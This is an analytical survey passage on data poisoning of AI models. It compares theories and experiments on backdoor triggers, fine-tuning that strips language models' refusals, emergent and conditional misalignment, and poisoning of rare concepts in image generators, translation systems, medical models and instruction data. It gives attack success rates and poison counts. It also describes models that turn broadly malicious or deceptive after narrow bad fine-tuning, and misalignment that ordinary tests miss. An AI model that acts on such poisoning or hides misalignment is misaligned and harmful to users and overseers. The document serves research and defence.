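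The next table applies their small-share formulas to classes that a clean model tells apart 93% of the time, for a backdoor meant to succeed 80% of the time. Strength is measured in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger's direction. The share is the poisoned fraction of the attacked class, which makes up half of the dataset.

| Poisoned share of the attacked class | Trigger strength without feature learning | Trigger strength with feature learning |
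|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.01% | 188 | 16.3 |

Seddik and Seddik's result explains how a model that learns its own features can be much easier to attack than linear theory suggests. It does not yield a constant poison count, although they present it as a mechanism for the near-constant count in language models. If the dataset size N grows a hundredfold and the poison count m stays the same, the poisoned share ε falls to a hundredth, and the trigger has to become 3.2 times as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every dataset size. For a fixed trigger, the theory implies a constant required share, so the poison count should have risen a hundredfold between 1,000 and 100,000 examples.

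The discrepancy is large in the worked example. A trigger of 5.2 standard deviations succeeds 80% of the time when 1% of the attacked class is poisoned. When only 0.01% is poisoned, the same formula gives a success rate of about 7.5%, barely above the 6.7% of such inputs that a clean model misclassifies.

Their experiments agree with the two exponents but do not test a constant count of poisoned examples. The main comparison varied the poisoned share from 1% to 36% of a fixed 10,000 training examples, so the share and the count changed together. For the image datasets, they drew the examples from bell curves fitted to the images instead of using the images themselves. The theory also sets the feature direction u to the one that best detects the trigger. When they trained u by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum.

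Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, distinguish between the trigger in the training data and the one the attacker uses later. The attacker can make the training trigger as strong as they like, but the later one may face practical limits, such as the size of a sticker on a road sign. They prove that, for a fixed trigger at test time, strengthening the training trigger first makes the attack more effective, then less. Very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model can fit them with hardly any weight on the trigger. They saw the same rise and fall in an image-recognition network at a 5% poisoning rate, averaged over 25 runs.

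For linear models trained with squared error, they derive the weight that the model places on the trigger as

Aα/(B + Cα²),

plus a term that vanishes for large problems. A and C are roughly proportional to ε when ε is small, and B does not depend on it. The largest possible value is A/(2√(BC)), which is proportional to √ε. So even an attacker who chooses the best training trigger loses nine tenths of the effect when the poison share falls to a hundredth. This theory does not produce a constant count either.

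If the attacker uses the same trigger in training and afterwards, the push towards the wrong class is α times the weight in the formula, or Aα²/(B + Cα²). This push depends on εα², as it does in Seddik and Seddik's version without feature learning, so the two theories are similar in this case. The push never falls as α grows. A stronger trigger in training weakens the attack only when the attacker can't use it at full strength later.

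Flynn and colleagues find that models are most vulnerable to triggers along directions in which clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, because the required trigger strength is proportional to the standard deviation of the clean data along the trigger's direction. However, their paper describes high-variance directions as easier to exploit, which contradicts the formula.

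In both models, clean examples vary at least a little along the trigger's direction, which limits how much the learner relies on it. As this variation shrinks towards zero, so does the strength required by Seddik and Seddik's formula, whatever the poison share. An artificial string that never occurs in clean documents is close to this extreme case. For such a trigger, the theory implies that any amount of poison is enough, so it doesn't explain why 100 documents fail and 250 succeed.

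Both theories seem to leave out the course of training. They describe the model that minimises the average loss, in which each poisoned example has a weight of 1/N. The language models in the experiments of Souly and colleagues went through their data only about once. In such training, a poisoned example changes the model when it is processed, by an amount that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples processed together, but not directly on N. With 50 poisoned examples, the model sees the trigger 50 times whether the dataset has 1,000 examples or 100,000, though the poisoned examples are further apart in the larger one. To explain why the number needed stays constant, a theory would have to show how many poisoned examples are enough and how much the model forgets between them. Seddik and Seddik leave training on finite samples to future work.

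## Changing a model's general behaviour by fine-tuning on a small dataset

Unlike backdoors, which leave a model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, some poisoning attacks change how the model behaves in general, for example by making it comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) calls this "safety alignment drift" and distinguishes it from backdoors because it needs no trigger. Without a trigger, poisoned examples compete directly with clean ones, so an attacker should need more of them as the clean data grows. The experiments mostly fit this expectation, but few vary the number of poisoned examples separately from their share of the dataset.

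### Why a few examples can be enough

Before fine-tuning, a model has already learned from a vast amount of text, some of it by or about people who lie, insult and break the law, so an attacker only has to make such behaviour more likely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One of the features that became more active, called the "toxic persona" in the paper, responds most strongly to pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters. Amplifying this feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

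Later work supports this explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and linked them to web documents about villains and domination. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted its scores on particular questions afterwards.

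Clean examples also offer little resistance at first. Suppose a model answers one kind of request badly with probability p, and a share s of the training examples of that kind are poisoned. Under the usual logarithmic loss, each poisoned example pushes the log-odds of a bad answer up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and each clean example pushes them down by an amount proportional to p. The average push is

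s(1 − p) − (1 − s)p = s − p.

When p is 1%, a poisoned example shifts the log-odds of a bad answer 99 times as much as a clean one does. Clean examples have a larger effect as bad answers become more common, and the two effects balance when p equals the local share, s. In this simplified model, the local share therefore determines where p settles. With a local share of 20%, p settles at 20% however long training continues. The number of examples determines how far p moves towards its final value. If an example can move the log-odds by at most 0.1, raising p from 1% to 50% takes about 56 poisoned examples with no clean ones.

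The fine-tuning dataset does not include the examples from the developer's earlier safety training, so those examples do not counteract harmful ones during fine-tuning. There may therefore be nothing to counteract a few dozen harmful examples, even if the developer used many thousands of examples to teach the model to refuse.

### Removing a model's refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned both models on harmful requests followed by compliant answers, making five passes through the data. They then gave the models 330 other harmful instructions and counted how many answers GPT-4 rated at the highest harmfulness score. For GPT-3.5 they also added clean examples in which the model refuses a harmful request.

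| Harmful examples | Refusals added | Poison share | Harmful answers, GPT-3.5 | Harmful answers, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 0 | 100% | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 91.8% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 91% | 72.1% | – |
| 100 | 50 | 67% | 26.4% | – |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 23.0% | – |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples alone did far more damage than fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples and 100 refusals, so the number of harmful examples can't explain the results. Increasing that number tenfold while keeping the harmful share of the dataset constant made almost no difference. The number did matter for Llama-2, where ten examples had a weaker effect than 50. Training on those ten took only five updates, which may have been too few to reach the full effect.

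The refusals had more influence than the simplified model predicts. At a share of 50%, it predicts that 50% of answers will be harmful, but the measured rate was 23%. One possible reason is that Qi and colleagues always took the fine-tuned model's most probable output, which favours whichever behaviour is slightly more likely. Another is that they counted only the worst answers as harmful.

Another run also used 100 harmful examples and 100 refusals, but added a trigger to the harmful requests. GPT-3.5 then gave harmful answers to 63.3% of test requests with the trigger and 4.2% of those without it. When the same mix was used without a trigger, the rate was 23.0%. This is only one comparison, but it fits the idea that a trigger stops clean examples from counteracting poisoned ones.

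Clean data on other subjects seems to offer much less protection. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used training sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful requests with compliant answers and the rest were passages from books. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour. Their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues, but 2% poison would be surprisingly effective if its share of the whole dataset were what mattered. The book passages contained no refusals to counteract the poison, so every harmful request in the training data had a compliant answer.

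Some of the damage may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the poison. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on Alpaca, a standard collection of harmless instructions and answers, and the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 refusals to the training data reduced the rate to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 reduced it no further. A poisoning experiment therefore needs a control model fine-tuned only on clean data, especially when the poison share is small.

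### Larger models are usually more susceptible

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), an early study of fine-tuning on many tasks at once, found that about 100 poisoned examples could make a model classify negative texts as positive whenever they contained a chosen phrase. This is strictly a backdoor, but the triggers were ordinary phrases that already had associations from pretraining. The attack also worked when the phrase was an insult.

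When 100 of roughly 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of the negative test texts, more than twice the rate of a model with 770 million. However, in a second experiment, where the poison was meant to ruin the model's output on any task, the largest model (11 billion parameters) was the most robust, losing 25.0 points of accuracy compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

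Bowen and colleagues tested the effect of model size more thoroughly by fine-tuning 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets that were up to 2% poisoned. Larger models generally learned more from the poison. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and for political bias, neither of which needed a trigger. The trend was in the same direction for a backdoor in computer code, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

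Gemma-2 was an exception, because its larger versions were less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest version may be unusually vulnerable, rather than its larger ones unusually robust. They found no sign that the effect of model size depended on the poison share, although this analysis was exploratory and covered only shares from 0.5% to 2%. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

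They suggest that this trend may occur because larger models learn more from each example or because their safety training is easier to undo. Testing whether size affects harmful behaviour more than harmless behaviour could help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a threshold measured on one model may not hold for another. Li and colleagues also tested several attacks under the same conditions and found that the attacks' success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size.

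### Thresholds for emergent misalignment

In the attacks on refusals, the model learns to do what the poisoned examples show, but training can also have much broader effects. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice after it was fine-tuned on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour learned from narrow bad data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that harmless versions of the same datasets do not produce comparable misalignment, so further training alone does not explain it.

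Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much bad data it takes to make a model misaligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of correct and incorrect answers, then tested it on 44 questions that might elicit malicious answers. When the examples were health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of them (1,500) were subtly wrong. When the examples were code, even mild misalignment required 75% of them (4,500) to be insecure.

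Ordinary testing may miss smaller effects. At 5% bad data, or 300 examples, the misalignment score was still zero, but the model's internal "toxic persona" feature was already substantially more active. The 25% threshold is therefore only where this test detected a change.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples but found much higher thresholds. In finance, health and law, moral misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. For code, they found none even at 90%. However, they warn in the conclusion of sharply worse alignment at 10–25% incorrect data, which contradicts the results section, where they describe the effect at those levels as insignificant.

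Sampling may explain part of the gap, because Ouyang and colleagues always took the model's most probable output. This method can entirely miss a malicious answer that the model gives one time in ten, whereas repeated random sampling would usually find it. The training data and graders also differed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that reported rates depend on the dataset, model, training set-up, judge and scoring threshold, and that damage to a model's abilities can look like misalignment.

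Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a much lower threshold in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They mixed wrong medical advice into about 10,000 ordinary instructions and answers, then tested whether the model would contradict under pressure what it otherwise stated as fact. With 1% bad data, or about 100 examples, the honesty score fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B but only 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, relative to the models before fine-tuning.

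| Bad data | Model | Approximate N | Poison share at which an effect appeared | Poison count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice, Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 | 25% | 1,500 |
| Insecure code, Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 | 75% | 4,500 |
| Finance, health or law, Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 | Above 75% | Above 4,500 |
| Code, Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 | None up to 90% | None up to 5,400 |
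| Medical advice among general instructions, Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |

Hu and colleagues also report that deception rose at 2% bad data in Qwen but only at around 30% in Llama. The evidence for both figures is weak. Qwen's deception rate was 18.9% after fine-tuning on clean data and 22.8% with 2% bad data, which matches 34 and 41 deceptive answers out of 180. The seven-answer difference could easily be chance, and Qwen's rate before any fine-tuning was 21.7%. The increase in Llama was only slightly larger.

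Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between health advice and code in their own results to how they generated each kind of data, so the table doesn't show that health advice is inherently more dangerous. Individual examples also vary in influence, according to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, so 1,500 bad answers from one dataset may not have the same effect as 1,500 from another.

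The thresholds also depend on the model and how long it is trained. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and more severe misalignment in larger models (correlation 0.67). Models learned the narrow task first and became misaligned later, so stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment. In such cases, the same number and share of poisoned examples can have different effects depending on when training stops.

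### When dilution only hides the change

Mixing in clean data can hide misalignment from ordinary tests without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful chat. On the standard questions, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as Python code.

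| Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers in code format, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers in code format, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The local share can explain much of this pattern. The clean chat resembles the standard questions, so the model has mostly clean examples to learn from for those questions. Little of the chat resembles a coding task, so nearly all the relevant examples are poisoned whether insecure code makes up 20% of the dataset or 90%. For GPT-4o, the misalignment rate in code format was almost the same at both shares. The larger rise for GPT-4.1 suggests that the overall share or the count still had some effect.

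This also helps explain why clean chat prevented misalignment on the standard questions so much better than the secure code that Wang and colleagues used. GPT-4o still became mildly misaligned when 25% of the mix was secure code, whereas 10% chat kept its answers to those questions almost entirely free of misalignment.

Mixing in clean examples that look more like the poisoned ones can also leave a model misaligned only on certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues built a dataset of recipes in which every fish recipe was harmful and every other recipe was safe. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers to a question about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Misalignment on such questions increased with the share of harmful recipes.

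In effect, the model had learned a backdoor that nobody designed. When the poisoned examples share a recognisable feature that the clean ones lack, training can confine the bad behaviour to inputs with that feature, which then acts as a trigger even if the attacker never chose one.

Later fine-tuning on clean data has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, the model gave almost no misaligned answers in their tests. But Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment on prompts with code-related cues after fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats.

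### Does the share or the count decide?

To separate the effect of the fraction of poisoned examples from the effect of their number, an experiment has to change one while holding the other constant. The mixing experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues don't do this, because both teams kept the dataset at 6,000 examples, so 25% poison always meant 1,500 poisoned examples.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 on data that made it favour a chosen religion, and varied both the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data. Using 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as using 4,000 with 6,000. Both datasets were 40% poisoned. They conclude that the attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, in contrast to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied.

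Qi and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 agree. When every example was harmful, their attack worked about equally well with 10 or 100 examples, but it became much weaker when refusals lowered the harmful share. Both experiments suggest that untriggered changes depend mainly on the poisoned share once there are enough poisoned examples for the model to learn from. The comparison with Bowen and colleagues' book passages suggests that the relevant share is the local one. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that the success of a backdoor trained alongside contrast examples depended on the size of the training set as well as the poisoned share.

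The evidence is still limited. Draganov and colleagues' comparison covers only a twofold difference in dataset size, while Souly and colleagues varied theirs a hundredfold. The attacker's share of the data was also high, at 40% or more in both Draganov and colleagues' comparison and Qi and colleagues' mixtures. Dataset size may affect vulnerability differently when an attacker controls 0.1% of a large fine-tuning dataset.

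These experiments don't settle whether emergent misalignment depends on the share of wrong answers or on their number. One could test this by training on 1,500 wrong health answers and increasing the number of correct ones from 4,500 to 450,000. If the share matters, the misalignment that Wang and colleagues saw at 25% should fade as the share drops towards 0.3%, but if the number matters, it should persist. The test would have to include questions that resemble the wrong answers more closely than the correct ones, since it could otherwise miss misalignment that appears only on such questions. It would also need one series of runs with a fixed number of passes through the data and another with a fixed number of updates, because enlarging the dataset while holding one fixed changes the other.

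## Rare subjects and specialised domains

Clean examples of the same kind counteract poison that has no trigger, so an attacker should need less poison for subjects that few training examples cover. A model trained on a million documents, for example, may have learned about diabetes from many thousands and about a rare inherited disorder from a few dozen. Researchers have attacked rare concepts in image generators, small subgroups in classifiers, medical facts, languages with little training data and individual tasks. Only the work on image generators directly varied the amount of clean data on the targeted subject.

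### The local share of a subject

Suppose an attacker adds 50 poisoned documents to a million clean ones. The poisoned documents make up 0.005% of the dataset whatever their subject. If they are about a disease that 200,000 clean documents cover, their local share, m/(m + c), is 0.025% of the documents on that disease. If only 50 clean documents cover the disease, the local share is 50%.

To reach a local share s on a subject with c clean documents, the attacker needs

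m = c·s/(1 − s)

poisoned documents, so the number grows in proportion to c.

| Clean documents on the disease | Local share of 50 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents for a 2% local share | Poisoned documents for a 50% local share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | about 1 | 50 |
| 2,500 | 2% | about 51 | 2,500 |
| 200,000 | 0.025% | about 4,080 | 200,000 |

A dataset can be specialised without its subject being rare. If a developer keeps only the 200,000 documents on the common disease, the same 50 poisoned documents rise from 0.005% to 0.025% of the dataset, but their local share, measured among documents on that disease, stays at 0.025%. If the local share determines whether the attack succeeds, specialisation makes the attack easier only when the specialised dataset contains fewer clean documents on the subject than a general one would.

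### Sparse concepts in image generators

*Nightshade* provides the most direct evidence. Shan and colleagues trained an image generator from scratch on a million captioned pictures and attacked 121 concepts, such as "dog" or "cubism". On average, 2,260 of the clean pictures related to each concept. In a simple version of the attack, the poisoned examples paired captions about one concept with pictures of another. An automatic classifier labelled 77% of the generated pictures as wrong with 500 poisoned examples, and 92% with 1,000. The poisoned examples made up only 0.05% and 0.1% of the whole dataset, but about 18% and 31% of the examples related to the attacked concept.

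They then developed optimised poisoned pictures, which work in far smaller numbers, and tested how clean data affects them. The number of poisoned pictures needed for a 90% success rate rose linearly with the number of clean pictures related to a concept, averaging 2% of that number. If only the poison count mattered, the number needed would have stayed the same.

Across 15 kinds of object, the attack worked better on those that were rarer in the training data. Its success correlated strongly with the number of pictures related to the object in meaning, but only weakly with the number of captions containing the exact word. So clean pictures of puppies and wolves seem to partly protect the concept "dog" from poisoning.

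If the 2% figure holds for large datasets, the attack would take many more poisoned pictures than the paper's headline figure of fewer than 100. LAION-Aesthetic has 600 million pictures, of which about 72,000 are related to "alien" and 5.6 million to "neon". At 2%, an attacker would need about 1,400 poisoned pictures for "alien" and 112,000 for "neon". These estimates extrapolate far beyond the million pictures in the experiment, and the 2% rule may not hold for concepts with few related pictures either. For a concept with 2,260 related pictures, it gives 45 poisoned ones, but Shan and colleagues report only 70–80% success with 50.

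The headline figure comes from a different situation, in which a developer updates an existing model with new data. Shan and colleagues took three pretrained generators, already trained on an average of 986,000 clean pictures per concept, and trained them further on 100,000 new ones. The simple attack succeeded 85% of the time with 750 poisoned pictures and more than 90% of the time with 1,000. This is only slightly more than it took to poison the model trained from scratch, although the pretrained models had been trained on over 400 times as much clean data per concept.

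The 1,000 poisoned pictures make up 0.1% of the pictures related to the targeted concept if the pretraining pictures are counted. If only the pictures in the update are counted, the share is probably above 80%, because 100,000 random pictures would contain only about 160 related to a typical concept. The second figure fits the high success rate much better. Earlier clean data also gave little protection when a few harmful examples undid a language model's refusals.

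### Subgroups in classifiers

In classifiers, the counterpart of a rare subject is a small group of similar inputs, such as photographs of older men. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* introduced attacks on such groups. The attacker could only add examples and did not know the training data, but had a separate sample of the same kind. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 126 poisoned examples caused a 74% error rate on one subgroup, while accuracy on other pictures barely changed. In a set of face photographs, 29 poisoned examples raised the error on one subgroup by 50%. These individual successes show that such attacks can work with few poisoned examples, but not how much the size of the group matters.

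*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised learner that gives every member of a subgroup the most common label in that subgroup. An attacker succeeds by reversing more than half of the subgroup's labels, so the number of changes needed grows with the subgroup's size, from 26 in a group of 50 to 100,001 in a group of 200,000. The paper's theorem allows the attacker 2c changes, where c is the subgroup's expected size, in case the sample contains more members than expected. The attack then fails with a probability of at most exp(−9c/5), which is under 3% even when c is 2.

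Real models don't treat each subgroup separately, but Gupta and colleagues argue that larger ones come closer to doing so because they can memorise small groups. In their 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text, models with more parameters were more vulnerable.

Some evidence also counts against a simple link between rarity and vulnerability. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found large differences in vulnerability between subgroups of the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records. According to Gupta and colleagues, these differences did not correlate with subgroup size. If an attack's success depends on the poison's share of a group's data, smaller groups should need fewer poisoned examples, but not fewer relative to their size. The finding therefore conflicts with this explanation only if vulnerability is measured by the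 number of poisoned examples.

The result may also be due to the study's use of linear classifiers, which draw a single straight boundary through all the data. An attacker can't move that boundary for one subgroup without affecting others, so a subgroup's position relative to the boundary and to its neighbours may matter more than its size. The idealised learner in *Fragile Giants* is the opposite extreme, and neural networks lie somewhere between the two.

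### Medical misinformation in pretraining data

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested how false medical articles affect language models by inserting them into the Pile, a large public training set that includes medical papers. Their main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, was that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The million tokens came from 2,000 generated articles. The poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

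The local share of poisoned data was much higher than the overall 0.001%. The training set mentioned each of the study's 60 medical topics more than 200,000 times on average, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. If vaccines were an average topic and each false article counts as one mention, about 1% of vaccine mentions were poisoned, a thousand times the overall share. The local share would be higher if the false articles mentioned vaccines repeatedly.

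Adding more poison had a fairly weak effect. Kowatek reports that just over 7% of answers were harmful with 0.001% poison and just over 10% with ten times as much. Both figures concern vaccines, a common subject, so they provide little evidence about rare diseases. Testing the effect of rarity would require adding the same number of false articles on a disease with 50 clean documents and on one with 200,000.

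Alber and colleagues also estimated that a similar attack on the largest version of Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that success depends on the poisoned share of the whole dataset. If it depends on the number of poisoned articles, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, 2,000 might still be enough. If it depends on the poisoned share of the text about vaccines, the number needed depends on how much of the additional text concerns vaccines.

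The figure of 40,000 articles for Llama 2 is a projection from smaller experiments, but summaries of the study can make it look like a measurement. NYU Langone, where the research team works, describes the experiment as injecting misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

### Small languages in translation systems

A multilingual translation system usually has far less data for some language pairs than for others. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could use a language pair with little data to corrupt translation for a pair with much more. They trained a model on 98.8 million sentence pairs in English and five Asian languages. Of these, 54 million paired Indonesian with English, but only 430,000 paired Malay with Javanese.

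Researchers put 1,024 poisoned sentence pairs into the Malay–Javanese portion of a translation model's training data and none anywhere else. The poison made up 0.001% of the whole dataset and 0.24% of that language pair. It was meant to make the model produce a wrong word when a certain word appeared in the sentence. The attack worked in 14–40% of test sentences from Malay to Javanese, depending on how the researchers constructed the poison and whether they started from a pretrained model. It also worked in 13–20% of sentences from Indonesian to English, even though that pair had over 100 times as much data and all of it was clean.

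Here the trigger is often an ordinary word that also appears in clean sentences, so researchers can test whether those sentences dilute a backdoor. Wang and colleagues compared different kinds of trigger in a further experiment with 4,096 poisoned pairs.

| Trigger | Success, Malay to Javanese | Success, Indonesian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word | 90.9% | 10.2% |
| Noun that Malay and Indonesian share | 84.3% | 19.3% |
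| Noun found only in Indonesian | – | 32.0% |
| Adjective that Malay and Indonesian share | 60.2% | 10.7% |
| Adjective found only in Indonesian | – | 19.0% |
| Number, replaced with another | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| Number, with something added | 57.8% | 0.3% |

In the poisoned language pair, the attack worked best with invented words, which rarely appear in clean text, and worst with numbers, which are common in every language. In Indonesian-to-English translation, it worked better with words found only in Indonesian than with words also found in Malay. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of clean data for the shared words. That is consistent with the role of the local share, because more clean examples of a word make the poisoned ones a smaller share of the total.

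The amount of clean data seems to matter, but so does how easily the poison's effect carries over from one language pair to another. Invented words had almost no clean examples competing with the poison, yet in Indonesian-to-English translation, attacks on them succeeded less often than attacks on ordinary nouns. In Indonesian-to-Javanese translation, attacks succeeded more often on nouns shared with Malay than on Indonesian-only nouns (58% compared with 40%). Numbers may also be hard to attack because a translation model learns to copy them unchanged.

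An experiment with Tamil shows how much this depends on shared vocabulary. Tamil has its own script, while the other five languages use Latin letters. When the poison was in the 70,000 Tamil–Javanese sentence pairs, the attack worked nearly 90% of the time from Tamil into Javanese and about 62% of the time from Tamil into English or Indonesian, but never from English into Indonesian. Because of the difference in script, comparing Tamil with Malay doesn't isolate the effect of size, so the high success rate in such a small language pair doesn't by itself show that the local share matters.

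Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Malay–Javanese is not an especially small language pair by real-world standards. Deployed systems may also cover hundreds of languages rather than six, so it is unclear how far poison would spread in them.

### A single task in instruction data

A subject can be so rare that it has no clean examples. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open language models on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples from a 21st task. In the main experiment, this task was to write a poem from a title, and the poisoned poems mentioned something the attacker chose, such as a country or a year. The poison share was 1%, but the local share was 100% because every poem example was poisoned. The request for a poem therefore acted like a backdoor trigger that never occurs in clean data.

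On average, 38.8% of the poems that the fine-tuned models wrote for new titles contained the attacker's content. With the most effective version of the attack for each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models. On other tasks, the content appeared in about 0.5% of outputs. Model size made no consistent difference, unlike in the experiments by Bowen and colleagues.

The models also generalised beyond the exact wording of the ten examples. In one version, the poisoned poems contained seven different years, but the models used 39 different years on average, most of which were not in the poison.

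However, success varied enormously while the local share stayed at 100% and the count at ten.

| Difference between the attacks | Average success in the first case | Average success in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen word appears once or five times in each poisoned poem | 26.0% | 57.7% |
| Outputs of 100 or 1,000 words | 33.7% | 11.4% |
| Poems from a title or stories from given facts | 38.8% | 12.3% |
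| Training on answers only or on instructions and answers | 38.6% | 17.7% |
| Training a small set of added weights or the whole model | 43.1% | 4.7% |

The local share can't explain any of these differences. Several of them affect how strongly each poisoned example reinforces the unwanted behaviour, or how easily that behaviour fits the task. For example, a story that must include certain facts has less room to mention an unrelated country than a poem on any subject.

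The attack in the last row, where the whole model was trained, was weaker. Sun and colleagues suggest that training all the weights dilutes the poison, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower for the whole model, which could explain the weaker attack by itself. The result may therefore give false reassurance to developers who train the whole model.

The number of poisoned examples also matters. In a smaller test with one model and the story task, doubling that number from 10 to 20 raised the success rate in seven of eight settings, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%, even though the local share was 100% both times. A high local share therefore seems to remove the competition from clean data, but the model still needs enough examples to learn what the attacker wants.

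*PoisonForge* included no clean examples of the poisoned task, so it doesn't show how much protection they would give. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which tests ways to audit models for this attack, also assumes there are no such examples. A useful next experiment would keep the ten poisoned poems and add 10, 100 or 1,000 clean ones. To separate the effect of clean poems from that of a larger dataset, other runs could add the same numbers of examples from unrelated tasks.

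### Does specialisation raise vulnerability?

These results make it plausible that models are easier to poison on rare subjects, but there are at least three reasons to doubt that this makes specialised models more dangerous.

A model can learn about a rare subject from related data. Much of what documents on common blood disorders contain also applies to a rare one, but the local share ignores these documents if it counts only those that name the rare disease. Each clean document could instead have a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it informs the model about the subject, and c would then be the sum of the weights. Suppose a disease has 50 clean documents of its own, each with a weight of 1, and 10,000 on related diseases, each with a weight of 0.05. Then c is 550 rather than 50, and the local share of 50 poisoned documents falls from 50% to 8.3%. Shan and colleagues' count of related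 pictures is a crude version of this, with every weight either 0 or 1.

Related data helps protect some facts more than others. A model might infer from similar diseases that a disorder runs in families, but it can't infer the dose of the only drug approved for it. For isolated facts like this, vulnerability depends on the number of examples about the fact itself, as it does in the memorisation task, where that number is roughly N/n₀.

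Poisoned data about one subject can worsen a model's output on related subjects, just as clean data can improve it. When Shan and colleagues used 100 pictures to poison one concept in a pretrained image generator, the model got 85% of its pictures of that concept wrong. The error rate was 76% for the five or so closest concepts, 69% for the next 13, and 5% for the most distant, which was no higher than for a clean model.

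Wan and colleagues found something similar in language models when a trigger phrase linked the tasks. Their poison damaged answers on tasks absent from the fine-tuning data, and the variety of poisoned tasks mattered more than the number of examples for each. Poisoning 18 tasks lowered scores by 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the tasks, while poisoning 36 lowered them by 42.9 to 46.0. With as few as five poisoned examples per task, the average drop was still 38.8 points.

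Another objection is that it is harder to get poisoned documents into specialised datasets. The local share takes the number of poisoned documents as given, but an attacker has to get them past whoever selects the data. If a curator accepts one in 100 of the attacker's documents, the attacker has to submit 5,000 to place 50. Nearly all the experiments in this area skip this step by putting the poison directly into the training set.

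The strength of this objection depends on where the data comes from. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that some clinical models were trained on published biomedical articles and others on hospital records with patients' identities removed. An outsider can put an article online, but adding false patient records would normally take an insider or a compromised supplier.

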